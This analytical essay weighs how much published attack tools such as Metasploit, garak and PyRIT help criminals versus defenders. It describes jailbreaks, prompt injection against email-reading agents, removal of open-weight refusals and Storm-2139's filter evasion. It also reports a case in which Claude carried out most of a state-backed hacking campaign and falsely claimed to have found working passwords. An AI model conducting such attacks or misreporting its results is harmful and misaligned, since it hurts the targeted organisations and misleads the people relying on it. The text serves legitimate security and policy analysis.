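The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses some of these correlations to forecast exploitation. For each catalogued flaw, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams publishes a daily estimate of the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. A company with thousands of flaws to repair can start with those that have the highest probabilities.

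One input to the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is whether Metasploit has a module for the flaw. The effect was easiest to see in the first version, a simple formula from 2019 that Jay Jacobs and other researchers designed to forecast exploitation over a year. Working exploit code in Metasploit or a similar framework multiplied the estimated odds of exploitation by about 7.4, while a proof of concept multiplied them by about 4.5. A flaw with a 1% chance of exploitation would have about a 7% chance if it also had a module. Later versions use many more inputs and a more complex model, so a module no longer has one fixed effect.

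The larger multiplier for finished exploits is consistent with Metasploit adding something to rough public code. The formula also accounted for the software's maker and the type of flaw, so it is more informative than a comparison of raw counts. But EPSS can forecast attacks without separating cause from correlation. If Metasploit's volunteers are simply good at choosing flaws that criminals will want, a new module is still a useful warning and the forecasts would be just as accurate. Rapid7 therefore can't use EPSS to estimate how many attacks it would prevent by rejecting a module.

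EPSS is not fully independent confirmation of Kenna's findings either. Jacobs worked on both, and Kenna Security says Fortinet supported the research behind both. If Fortinet's sensors detect attacks that use public exploits more easily than other attacks, the same bias could affect both.

### AI agents that run the tools

Litvak found that attackers avoided tools they had to understand. An AI agent that can read a tool's documentation, run the tool and interpret the results might remove that obstacle. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes the best-known case so far. In September, Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Anthropic's Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

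The operators told Claude it was working for a security company on authorised tests. They connected it to mostly open tools, including network scanners, password crackers and programs for exploiting databases. Claude looked for weaknesses, tested exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data it found. Anthropic estimates Claude did 80–90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps such as moving from reconnaissance to an active attack.

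The GTG-1002 campaign shows that an agent can do much of what a Metasploit user once had to do personally. It is weaker evidence that agents let unskilled people run such attacks, because the operators needed considerable skill to build the system that divided the attack into tasks and connected Claude to the tools. Claude also sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. An unskilled attacker would have had more trouble noticing these mistakes.

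Claude clearly saved GTG-1002 labour by letting a few people pursue many targets at once. This is closer to Bejtlich's complaint about cheaper attacks than to the fear of arming novices. The size of the gain is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without Claude. Anthropic's account also depends on its own records of how the group used Claude, most of which outsiders cannot check.

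The open tools and Claude contributed to the same attacks, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. Claude would have had to write more of the attack code without the tools, and the group would have needed more people to run them if it had not used Claude. If agents become good enough to guide a beginner through a whole attack, Litvak's advice to publish only complicated tools will protect fewer people, because the beginner will no longer need to understand the tools.

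## Whether published jailbreak probes help attackers as much

Researchers could study Metasploit's effects by comparing flaws that had public exploit code with flaws that had none. Nobody has a list of language model flaws that would allow a similar comparison, and the companies that run the models hold most of the attack records. Anyone estimating the uplift from garak or PyRIT (the attacks that would have failed without the tool) therefore has to infer it from how the tools work, tests of safeguards and a few documented crimes.

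### An exploit module and a jailbreak probe

Suppose one attacker wants the documents on an office's file server and has a Metasploit module for attacking it. Another has a garak probe and wants a hosted chatbot (one that runs on its provider's computers) to write something its safeguards should block.

| | Metasploit module, file server | Jailbreak probe, hosted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Skill removed | Writing the exploit and fitting a payload to it | Collecting, sending and judging many prompts |
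| What success yields | Control of a machine | Text the model should have refused to write |
| How long it works | Until each owner installs the patch | Until the provider changes the model or its filters |
| Who can stop it | Each owner separately | One provider, for all users |
| Who sees the attack | The owner, if anyone | The provider |
| Substitutes | Other ways into the same server | Prompts from forums, and other models |

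How much a published probe reduces the skill an attacker needs depends on the attack. Many jailbreaks are ordinary text, and Derczynski and colleagues describe a potential attacker as anyone with internet access and a decent command of natural language. Someone who can paste a prompt from a forum into a chat window has little use for garak and may find it harder to use than the chat window. garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo all require some programming or configuration, as Dheekonda and colleagues complain.

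garak saves more work when a program has to compute the attack. Derczynski and colleagues write that many published attacks exist only as research code, which needs significant changes before it will run in a general setting. garak includes versions of some of these attacks that run against any model. Moore had much the same complaint about public exploits in 2003 and much the same solution, so for these attacks the comparison with Metasploit is close.

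A jailbreak's output helps a criminal only if it is accurate, usable and hard to find elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies distinguishes a single toxic output from a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets harmful and accurate answers to many different requests. Many of the failures garak looks for are of the first kind.

A universal jailbreak can yield much more. The UK AI Security Institute has found one for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In a separate study, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering viruses. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for those who used leading models than for those who had only the internet. If 20% of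 the internet-only group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 54% of the group with models would have. A jailbreak that unlocked such help could matter a great deal, although an attacker with a feasible protocol would still have to carry out the experiment successfully.

File server owners each have to install a patch, whereas a provider can change a hosted model for everyone at once. In the earlier invented case, the owners of 100,000 vulnerable machines repaired 90% of them within six months. If repairs continue at the same proportional rate, attackers get as much total opportunity as if every machine stayed vulnerable for 2.6 months (6 / ln 10) and was then repaired. A jailbreak that works from every user's account on a chatbot therefore gives attackers less opportunity than an exploit module for those machines only if the provider blocks it within 2.6 months.

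Providers sometimes act much faster than that. Derczynski and colleagues admit that the conversations they used to train garak's attacking model were somewhat stale, because developers had already used the same data to make models safer. But some providers evidently leave known attacks unblocked. The UK AI Security Institute found that some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find.

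The provider of a hosted chatbot also receives every prompt. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit against people who misused its AI service, the company normally stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and uses automatic classifiers to look for harmful content and patterns of abuse. Authorised employees may read whatever the classifiers flag, and customers who persist in abuse can lose access. Microsoft lets some approved customers turn this monitoring off.

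A garak user is easy to spot under such monitoring, because a single probe can send thousands of hostile prompts. In one experiment, Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for models from the company Cohere, because its service rejected prompts that were too toxic. A criminal who ran a full scan would risk losing the account and would show the provider which attacks to block. By contrast, Microsoft usually sees nothing when someone attacks a customer's Windows server with Metasploit.

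The most important difference is probably that someone attacking a model can switch to another one. An attacker who wants an office's documents has to get into that office's server, but someone who wants forbidden instructions can get them from any model that will give them. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports on a trial by the London organisation Tech Against Terrorism, which put 627 requests to 134 models. Of these, 81 gave a complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice.

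The models cannot have answered most of the requests, even though that result sounds as if nearly every model will help a terrorist. Users who openly stated a terrorist purpose got a usable reply in just under 2% of cases. The share rose to 16.9% for users who claimed a respectable purpose, so a simple lie achieves part of what a jailbreak does. The GTG-1002 hackers told Claude a similar lie, that they were carrying out authorised tests. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to support tests like its own, which gives it an interest in alarming results, though the low figure for users who stated a terrorist purpose hardly helps its case.

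### Hosted chatbots and the effort to break them

The UK AI Security Institute measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in each of two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The first system took them ten minutes and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

The experts broke the first system with an attack that was already public, but they had to invent a new one for the second. A library of known jailbreaks could therefore have helped an attacker a lot with the first system and very little with the second. The experts could presumably have used garak or PyRIT on the second system too, which suggests the public tools of the time would not have broken it in a few minutes.

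This comparison covers only two systems on one of the most heavily defended subjects, and Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". He also says his team took about five hours to jailbreak a single model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A published prompt could therefore fail for one purpose and work well for another on the same chatbot. Times also varied among recent models from different providers, from about 30 minutes to five hours.

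Davies attributes the progress mainly to targeted work by companies, such as separate classifiers that check conversations for harmful content. The institute's data from a public contest support him, since differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). A provider therefore can't count on a more capable model to resist published jailbreaks.

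In 2026 the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious request about computer attacks that OpenAI supplied for the test. The earlier seven-hour test covered a different subject, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards had become weaker. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

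FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also reports what attacks cost in the July 2026 test, which two of four models withstood. Reliably getting help with chemical, biological or computer attacks cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than half the average three-week rent that Allodi found for an exploit kit. An attacker who only wants instructions can use either of these models, so the strong safeguards on the two models that withstood the test protect the public less than they would if every provider had them.

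These hours and dollars measure the work of finding an attack, but using one that somebody else has found can take minutes. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to discover a jailbreak, and 50 people without the necessary skill would like to use it. They can't if the expert reports it privately, but if the expert publishes it as a probe, all 50 can try it until the provider blocks it. Stronger safeguards therefore make old published prompts less useful to attackers but a new one more useful, because fewer people could have found it on their own.

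### Open-weight models

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has little need for jailbreak probes. The UK AI Security Institute says that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and that whoever runs the model can switch off any additional monitoring. The developer cannot see the attack or fix copies people have already downloaded.

Some people also publish copies with the safeguards already removed. All 13 such copies failed in Tech Against Terrorism's test, according to The National. An unskilled attacker who downloads one and finds a computer that can run it will usually get answers without any jailbreak, so garak provides almost no uplift. Defenders may still want to scan an open-weight model they use in a product, because their users can attack it without access to its parameters.

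These copies also limit how much attackers gain from jailbreaking hosted models. In its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute puts the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a hosted model first became able to help with some crime in January, an open model might offer the same help between May and September. Once it did, jailbreaking the hosted model would no longer give criminals help they couldn't get elsewhere. The delay can still matter, because defenders can use it to prepare.

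The institute also reports early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning some harmful skills by leaving certain data out of its training. Jailbreaking such a model or removing its safeguards would not help an attacker much, although the institute considers it unclear how well leaving out data works in practice.

Open-weight models may also help people who attack hosted ones. Some automated attack methods need access to a model's parameters, and Dheekonda and colleagues cite research in which the resulting attacks also worked on models from other families. An attacker could therefore prepare in private and send a hosted chatbot only the most promising attempts, so its provider would have much less to notice. garak includes methods of this type, and Derczynski and colleagues call them powerful and highly transferable. But the research they cite dates from 2023, and providers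 have added many safeguards since.

### Agents that can reach other people's data

Suppose the office lets its chatbot read the staff's email, open their files and send messages. The chatbot is now an agent, and an attacker can try a prompt injection by emailing the office instructions meant for it. If the agent follows them and forwards confidential files, this harms the staff and their clients, even though none of them typed anything unusual.

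Much of what limits a probe's usefulness to attackers against a hosted chatbot no longer applies. Attackers can't use an open-weight model without safeguards instead, because it can't read the office's email. A successful attack lets them obtain data or trigger actions, which is closer to what a Metasploit payload provides. The model's provider still receives the hostile text, but through the office's account, so suspending that account would punish the victim.

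Repairs also become more like those for ordinary software when the model is used as an agent. The provider can train the model to ignore more injected instructions, which helps all customers at once. But thousands of offices also have to decide separately what their agents may do, such as whether an employee must approve each message to an outside address, and many will decide late or not at all.

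The attacker still needs to know, or guess, what the agent can access and how to get text into its input. PyRIT can deliver attacks by email or through a web page. One of garak's first probes tested whether a model would comply with covert requests to send a conversation to an outside server. Such a probe shows only whether the model complies. The attacker must still adapt the attack to the office's own tools, whereas the author of a Metasploit module has usually done the equivalent work.

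Metasploit has less of this advantage when many organisations use the same agent. If 10,000 offices used the same product, an email that worked on only 2% of them would compromise 200. An attacker could therefore try the email on every office, much as they would try a Metasploit module for a common file server.

In Gray Swan's tests, prompt injections nearly always compromised the weakest model and rarely compromised the strongest. This suggests that published prompt injections could help attackers a great deal against some agents and little against others. The tests do not show how often criminals attack agents or what they gain.

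An agent's own user can misuse it too. According to The Decoder, the institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also worked in multi-step tasks. When the attacker is the user, the provider can see and suspend them, as with an ordinary chatbot, but the victims may be organisations that have never used the model.

### What Storm-2139 used

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a criminal operation that the company calls Storm-2139. It divides the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often for money; and users, who mainly made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and later named four, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These details are Microsoft's allegations in a civil case.

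According to Microsoft, the group relied on two programs of its own. One, de3u, gave users a simple page for requesting images from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. The other was a *reverse proxy*, an intermediary server that passed these requests to Microsoft's service. Both used stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers to the service. Microsoft mentions neither garak nor PyRIT in its description of the tools. de3u did share one function with them, which was to report when a filter had rejected a request. Microsoft says this helped the group work out how to get around its filters.

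The group's business depended at least as much on access as on jailbreaks, and neither garak nor PyRIT would have supplied the keys it needed. Three of the users Microsoft sued do not seem to have made anything that broke its content rules, so they evidently wanted the stolen access itself.

The Storm-2139 case nevertheless supports the old complaint that published tools help unskilled attackers. The group put de3u on a public web page, and Microsoft says the program let "less sophisticated bad actors" use stolen keys without writing code. Several defendants ran their own versions of the proxy, including versions for Google's and other companies' AI services. A few programmers equipped many people who could not have built these tools, as critics said Moore had done. The group built de3u for abuse and Moore built Metasploit for testers, but how much a tool helps attackers depends on what they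 can do with it, whatever its author intended.

The case also shows how stolen keys make it harder for a provider to identify its attackers. Microsoft could see the requests, but they were made under the identities of legitimate customers. It discovered the abuse in late July 2024 and filed its lawsuit about five months later. The court then let it seize a website that the group needed, and some members began to blame one another. By Microsoft's count, the group had generated thousands of harmful images.

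### Why misuse of garak or PyRIT would be hard to see

No criminal use of garak or PyRIT is as well known as Turla's use of Metasploit. One of the many threat reports from AI companies may mention a case, but Storm-2139 is not an example. The lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that criminals don't use these tools, mainly because a probe leaves few traces.

Litvak could identify open tools because parts of their code remained in malware samples. A jailbreak, however, is just text, so a known prompt looks the same whether the attacker got it from garak, a forum or a friend. A provider might recognise a full garak scan from the sequence of prompts, but thousands of legitimate testers send the same sequence. If someone runs garak against an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider sees the prompts.

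Providers also decide what to make public. Microsoft maintains PyRIT and would have some reason not to disclose it if criminals used the tool. This probably does not explain the silence in the Storm-2139 case, since the lawsuit depended on an accurate description of the group's software. But a provider that quietly suspends an account has no particular reason to name the tool involved.

The lack of prominent cases is evidence against very widespread criminal use, unless public reports are extremely unlikely, but it is only very weak evidence against occasional use. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each criminal use had a 5% chance of leading to a public report that named the tool, 20 uses would produce no report 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The chance of no report from 100 uses would be below 1%. But if each use had only a 1% chance of being reported, 100 uses would produce no report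 37% of the time.

Even a confirmed case would not establish uplift, because prompts from a forum might have worked as well.

### Old prompts and automated attacks

Derczynski and colleagues concede that well-protected models may detect some or all of garak's prepared prompts. Most of these prompts came from published research or online communities, where criminals could already find them. An attacker who tries them on a hosted chatbot risks losing the account, and does not need them for an unprotected open-weight model. On this evidence, a library of old jailbreaks helps attackers less than a library of working exploits. Moore's defence, that the material was already public, fits these prompts better than it fitted Metasploit, because an old prompt usually needs no repair before use.

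This argument is harder to make for publishing tools that write new attacks. A provider can block a fixed prompt and its close variants, but PyRIT and garak can keep producing others. Forums are a poor substitute for such tools because they offer only what somebody has already written. Each successful attack is also worth more to an attacker as agents gain access to email, files and money. Both changes make the tools more like exploit frameworks than they were when garak first came out.

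The remaining obstacle for unskilled attackers is that these tools are fairly hard to use. Dheekonda and colleagues built their agent to remove that obstacle for professional testers. If it works as well as they claim, a criminal with access to something similar would gain more from it than from today's garak. But automated attacks need many attempts, and against a hosted model each attempt gives the provider another chance to notice. Davies expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other.

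General-purpose models may give beginners the skill they lack even if nobody publishes another attack tool. IBM's Patrick Fussell argues that beginners once had to set up a lab and work through many failures before they could use a published technique, which gave defenders time to respond. He says models trained on public security research now shorten that delay. If he is right, published research will help attackers a great deal, but that help will depend less on whether the research comes with a finished tool. This is his opinion about conventional hacking, and he offers no measurements.

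The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a draft scale that rates individual jailbreaks for computer attacks by something close to uplift. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three. They cover what attackers gain beyond existing models and tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak supports, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The first score matters most and limits the effect of the others. The Forum advises against relying on the draft, which is open for comment until 21 December.

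An old prompt from garak might get the maximum score for ease of discovery, because anyone can look it up, and still score low overall because it gives attackers nothing new. A new jailbreak of a well-defended model could score much higher. The Forum's baseline also changes as other models improve, so the same jailbreak may deserve a lower score two years later.

Rating jailbreaks one at a time can hide their combined effect. Two published jailbreaks that unlock the same help could both score zero for what attackers gain, because each is a substitute for the other. Toolmakers can likewise each point to the other's program as a substitute. The scale is also hard to apply to PyRIT itself, because its developers cannot know which jailbreaks its users will generate.

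## What defenders gain when attacks are published

Published probes give attackers some help, so the case for publishing them depends on what defenders gain. In their 2024 paper on garak, Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge the help to attackers but argue that finding weaknesses tends to make the whole ecosystem safer "when they are reported", and that published exploits have motivated research into defences.

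Each claim has one citation. The first is to Ali Ahmed and two colleagues' 2021 review of ways to disclose vulnerabilities, with and without a market for them. The second is to Blakley and Cranor's *Katie Moussouris* (2023), a magazine piece about a specialist in vulnerability disclosure. A researcher can disclose a flaw by privately telling the software's maker, so evidence that disclosure helps is not evidence for releasing a tool that carries out attacks. Both sources also predate garak, so they support the claim about language models only by analogy.

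Releasing garak makes chatbots safer only if someone uses it to find a weakness that others would have missed and reports it to a person who can repair it. That person then has to make a repair that keeps working when attackers change their prompts. These repairs also have to prevent more attacks than the release makes possible. Each step loses some of the benefit. In an invented example, if testers report 60% of the weaknesses they find, vendors repair half of those, and 40% of the repairs stop more than the reported prompt, then only 12 of every 100 weaknesses get a lasting repair.

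### What an exploit tells the owner of a server

The office with the vulnerable file server can run a published exploit to check whether the flaw is there. It can also record the attack's traffic and write a rule to detect it. An administrator who needs permission to take the server offline for an evening can show a manager how easily the exploit gets in. Supporters of early release expect this to speed up repairs. SoS-VO's *Publishing Exploits Early Doesn't Encourage Patching or Help Defense, Data Shows* summarises their argument as the claim that working code makes a flaw seem more real.

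Exploits are useful for checking repairs, because patches do not always work. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 41 repairs to MCP servers, which connect language models to other software, and found that four were still exploitable. The average repair changed about 200 lines of code, which gave developers many opportunities to make mistakes.

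GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) describes a similar failure in vLLM, a program for running language models. The first fix only turned off the vulnerable feature by default, so an attacker could still disrupt the server of anyone who turned it back on. A scanner that read the version number might have reported such a server as safe, but running an exploit would have shown that it was still vulnerable.

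Owners can get this help for only a small share of flaws. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws, or about 4%. Detection rules also depend less on public code than one might expect. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, most security vendors start writing them when a flaw's CVE entry appears.

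Kenna Security tested whether early exploit code makes owners repair their machines sooner, using records from nearly 500 organisations. Owners took 63 days on average when the code came out before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. They took 112 and 97 days respectively to repair half of the affected machines. (The averages are probably lower than these half-way points because they leave out machines that nobody had repaired by the end of the study.)

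Kenna started counting when the flaw entered the CVE list, so part of the ten-day difference may be time owners spent waiting for a patch. But Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) reports that in an earlier, smaller sample, owners were slower even after the patch came out. Neither study provides evidence that early exploit code made owners patch faster.

However, both groups of flaws had public exploit code and differed only in when it appeared. The comparison is evidence against releasing code before a patch, but it doesn't show whether releasing a Metasploit module afterwards leads people to install the patch sooner.

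The choice of software matters far more than the ten days. Organisations repaired half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took about 900 days to repair half of those in Linux and SAP software. Kenna's analysts attribute much of the faster repair to frequent automatic updates. An organisation whose software updates automatically does not need a published exploit to persuade its managers to install a fix.

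### Before and after the patch

Publication can also push the software's maker to release a patch sooner. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites research in which immediate disclosure brought patches forward by 35 days. This benefit comes from disclosing the flaw and does not necessarily require a working exploit.

The threat of publication may be enough to get a flaw fixed. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, gives them 120 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to a patch was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Makers seem to work to the deadline, although the sample has no comparison group of flaws without a deadline.

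Suppose a maker would patch a flaw 100 days after a private report, but 65 days after immediate disclosure. Disclosure would give attackers 35 fewer days before the patch, but it would reduce the total number of attacks in that time only if it raised the daily number by less than 54% (100/65 − 1). The increase can be much larger. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, in which the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times after it.

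The same study shows how silence harms defenders, since attackers had used those flaws for 312 days on average while most owners knew nothing about them. Publishing before a patch therefore makes most sense when many attackers already know the flaw, because publication can then add fewer attacks. It can also be justified when the maker refuses to act, and SC Media describes full disclosure as a fallback for that case.

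Many Metasploit modules come out after the patch, when owners can already fix the flaw, but most machines can still be vulnerable at that point. Unit 42 says that most exploits come out within a week of the patch, and the Cyentia Institute found that owners took about a month to repair half of the affected machines. If owners kept repairing half of the remaining machines each month, about 85% of the machines would still be vulnerable after one week and 12.5% after three months.

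A module released after three months would still let owners check their repairs but would give attackers far fewer targets. Kenna's analysts therefore recommend leaving more time between the patch and the exploit. Attackers can still study the patch to find the flaw, so waiting cannot prevent all the harm. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites research in which the release of a patch itself led to more attacks in the short run.

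### Where garak's and PyRIT's findings go

A garak user can turn a scan into a report for the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) with one more command. Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar explain in *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs* that the user then submits the report through an online form. The report goes to a public archive, so the model's maker learns of it only by reading the archive or hearing from someone else.

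AVID's *Database* received at least 50 such reports in February 2026 on Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a Moonshot AI model, each covering the results of one garak probe. AVID files them as measurements and has a separate category for results that pass a threshold for being critical. It also plans to record vulnerabilities, meaning failures that recur, but has published no new records of them because the definition is still changing. A Moonshot developer can therefore learn which probes somebody ran, but still has to work out which weaknesses the results have in common. The database also lists ordinary software flaws in AI programs by CVE number, which a maker can cite when it publishes a patch.

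The best-documented repairs come from Microsoft's tests of its own models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle in which a red team attacked candidate versions of Phi-3, partly with PyRIT, and Microsoft used the findings to help decide where the model needed more safety training. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that PyRIT helped the team find important vulnerabilities more quickly. These accounts are good evidence that PyRIT can lead to repairs, but Microsoft could have made the same repairs without publishing the tool.

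Crediting publication with repairs would require cases in which outsiders found the weaknesses. There is no well-known case from 2025 or 2026 of a vendor fixing a weakness that an outsider found with garak or PyRIT. Vendors do act on some reports about AI products. Mindgard's *Disclosures*, a count by a company that sells AI security testing, lists 156 vulnerabilities reported to 24 vendors, who accepted 132 and patched 98, or 63% of the total. Some of the remaining reports may be too recent for a patch. But Mindgard does not credit garak or PyRIT with these findings, and its list includes ordinary software flaws, such as one in an NVIDIA program for running models.

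Private reports can also work. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and neither organization had to publish the jailbreak first.

Defenders probably benefit more than the lack of public cases suggests, because an office that scans its own chatbot can rewrite the chatbot's instructions or choose another model without telling anyone. Such repairs depend on the tools being published, since the office could not have used one that Microsoft or NVIDIA kept to itself. Derczynski and colleagues write that their attacking model raises the "security poverty line" by making it easy to test models, presumably meaning that organisations with little money can now do more to protect themselves. This benefit is plausible, but nobody has counted how many offices scan their chatbots or what they repair afterwards.

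### Patching a server and retraining a chatbot

When the file server's maker adds the missing length check, the server rejects every over-long password. This blocks every attack that depends on one, including attacks that no one has written yet.

A chatbot's provider can train the model to refuse a reported jailbreak, or add a filter that blocks it. Either change may also stop similar prompts, but the provider has to test which ones. For example, a chatbot might refuse a role-play prompt in English but still comply when the attacker translates it or rewrites it as a poem.

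*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that attackers who adapted their methods to each defence got past published defences that had held up well against fixed attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) puts the number of defences bypassed at 12. A scan with known prompts can miss this weakness. Suppose a provider blocks all 100 prompts in a probe, but 30% of new variants still work. A second scan with the same prompts would report no failures, but an attacker who tried five new variants would have about an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵), assuming the variants succeed or fail independently.

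*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a two-week test in which Microsoft's red team found several risky behaviours, which the developers then addressed with more safety training. The team also computed strings of characters designed to defeat the safeguards of an older model, Phi-3-medium, and found that they did not work on Phi-4. This is encouraging, because Derczynski and colleagues had called attacks of this type highly transferable. But anyone can download Phi-4 and compute strings for it directly, and the failure of strings made for another model is only weak evidence that those would fail too.

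Repairs may last longer when a model is trained on attacks that keep changing. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's changing attacks, and the model then resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, though other attackers might do better. OpenAI got this benefit while keeping GPT-Red secret, which weakens the claim that defenders need attacks to be public. But a small company that cannot afford its own GPT-Red has more to gain from published tools.

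The office can also make a lasting fix without changing the model. If an employee has to approve every email the chatbot sends to an outside address, a prompt injection can't forward confidential files on its own, however the attacker words it. The employee might still approve a bad message, but the protection no longer depends on the model recognising the attack. A successful probe can help persuade a manager to accept the extra approval step, much as an exploit can help justify taking a server offline. Derczynski and colleagues likewise expect a garak scan to help decision makers set better-informed policy for a model.

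### How probes age

Publishing a probe gradually makes it less useful as a test. Developers may train their models on its prompts deliberately, or the prompts may enter the training data by accident because they are on the web. In an appendix, Derczynski and colleagues describe this decline as dataset "rot". Models get better at handling the published prompts, while fewer of those prompts resemble what attackers currently send. Scores therefore improve even if the models are no safer against new attacks.

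In an invented example, a new probe has 200 prompts, all typical of current attacks, and a chatbot fails on 60 of them, or 30%. Two years later, the provider has trained the chatbot to refuse 180 of the prompts, and only the other 20 still resemble what attackers use. The chatbot fails on 10 of those 20. Its failure rate on the whole probe is now 5%, although current attacks succeed half the time. Anyone comparing the two scans would conclude that the chatbot had become much safer, when it had become more vulnerable to current attacks. An accurate detector would not correct this mistake, because the problem is the choice of prompts.

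A Metasploit exploit continues to test for the same flaw, even if attackers lose interest in it as server owners install the patch. An exploit from 2008 can still break into a server that nobody has patched since, and its failure on a patched server usually means that the flaw is gone.

An old probe is still useful when a model fails it, because the failure shows that an attacker needs only a prompt that has been public for years and that the provider has not dealt with it. The UK AI Security Institute found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which suggests that old probes are worth running. A pass is much weaker evidence, since it may show only that the provider has seen the same prompts.

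Defenders also benefit from some of the ageing of published jailbreaks. If every provider trains its models to refuse one, attackers can no longer use it, though testers also lose a good test. A provider might have made the same fix after a private report, without giving other attackers a chance to use the jailbreak first, but a report to one provider would not have warned the others.

Probes kept private, such as those Mozilla reserves for paying customers, stay useful as tests for longer. But outsiders cannot check them, and an office that relies on free tools cannot use them.

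Another remedy is to generate new attacks, as both garak and PyRIT can. This should remain useful to defenders after the prepared prompts are outdated, but new attacks also help attackers more than old prompts do. Publishing an attack generator therefore needs a stronger defensive justification than publishing a list of known jailbreaks. So far, the clearest evidence of repairs comes from companies testing their own models.

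## Laws and release rules for dual-use tools

Metasploit and garak are *dual-use* tools, which authorised testers and criminals can use for opposite purposes. A ban on every program that can break into a computer would stop both groups, so lawmakers have tied criminal liability to a tool's design, to what its maker or supplier intended or expected, or to what a user did with it.

Suppose a tester writes a Metasploit module for the flaw in the office's file server and posts it online a week after the patch comes out. A year later, the tester posts a garak probe with a new jailbreak for a popular hosted chatbot. The tester attacks only systems whose owners have agreed to it, but anyone can download both tools.

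### The Budapest Convention

Many national laws on hacking tools are based on the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that members of the Council of Europe and several other countries signed in Budapest in 2001. Article 6 requires these countries to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into systems, intercepting data or sabotage. It is only a crime if the supplier intends such a use, and the article excludes authorised testing.

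According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the drafters debated at length how to treat dual-use tools. A rule limited to programs made only for crime would have been almost impossible to enforce, because prosecutors could rarely have proved that a program had no other purpose. If the rule had covered every program, guilt would have depended entirely on intent. The drafters chose to cover programs made "primarily" for crime, which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools.

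The drafters' examples of forbidden programs include those "designed or adapted to gain access to computer systems", which describes every exploit module. A tester's module works the same way as a criminal's exploit, so it is lawful because of its purpose. The drafters also counted putting such tools online, or compiling links to them, as making them available.

Countries may opt out of most of Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, but they must all criminalise the sale and distribution of passwords and access codes. The stolen API keys that Storm-2139 used fit that rule much better than any jailbreak does.

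### Germany's section 202c

Germany implemented Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime in August 2007 by adding Section 202c to its criminal code. The section made it a crime to produce, obtain or distribute computer programs whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data, with a penalty at the time of up to a year in prison. The government argued that anyone could download such tools anonymously and use them easily, much as critics had said of Metasploit.

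The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, objected that a program's purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses it. Within six weeks, the magazine TecChannel had filed a criminal complaint against the BSI, the government's information security office. The BSI had promoted the password cracker John the Ripper, according to *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), a note on the case by the law firm Feil Rechtsanwälte.

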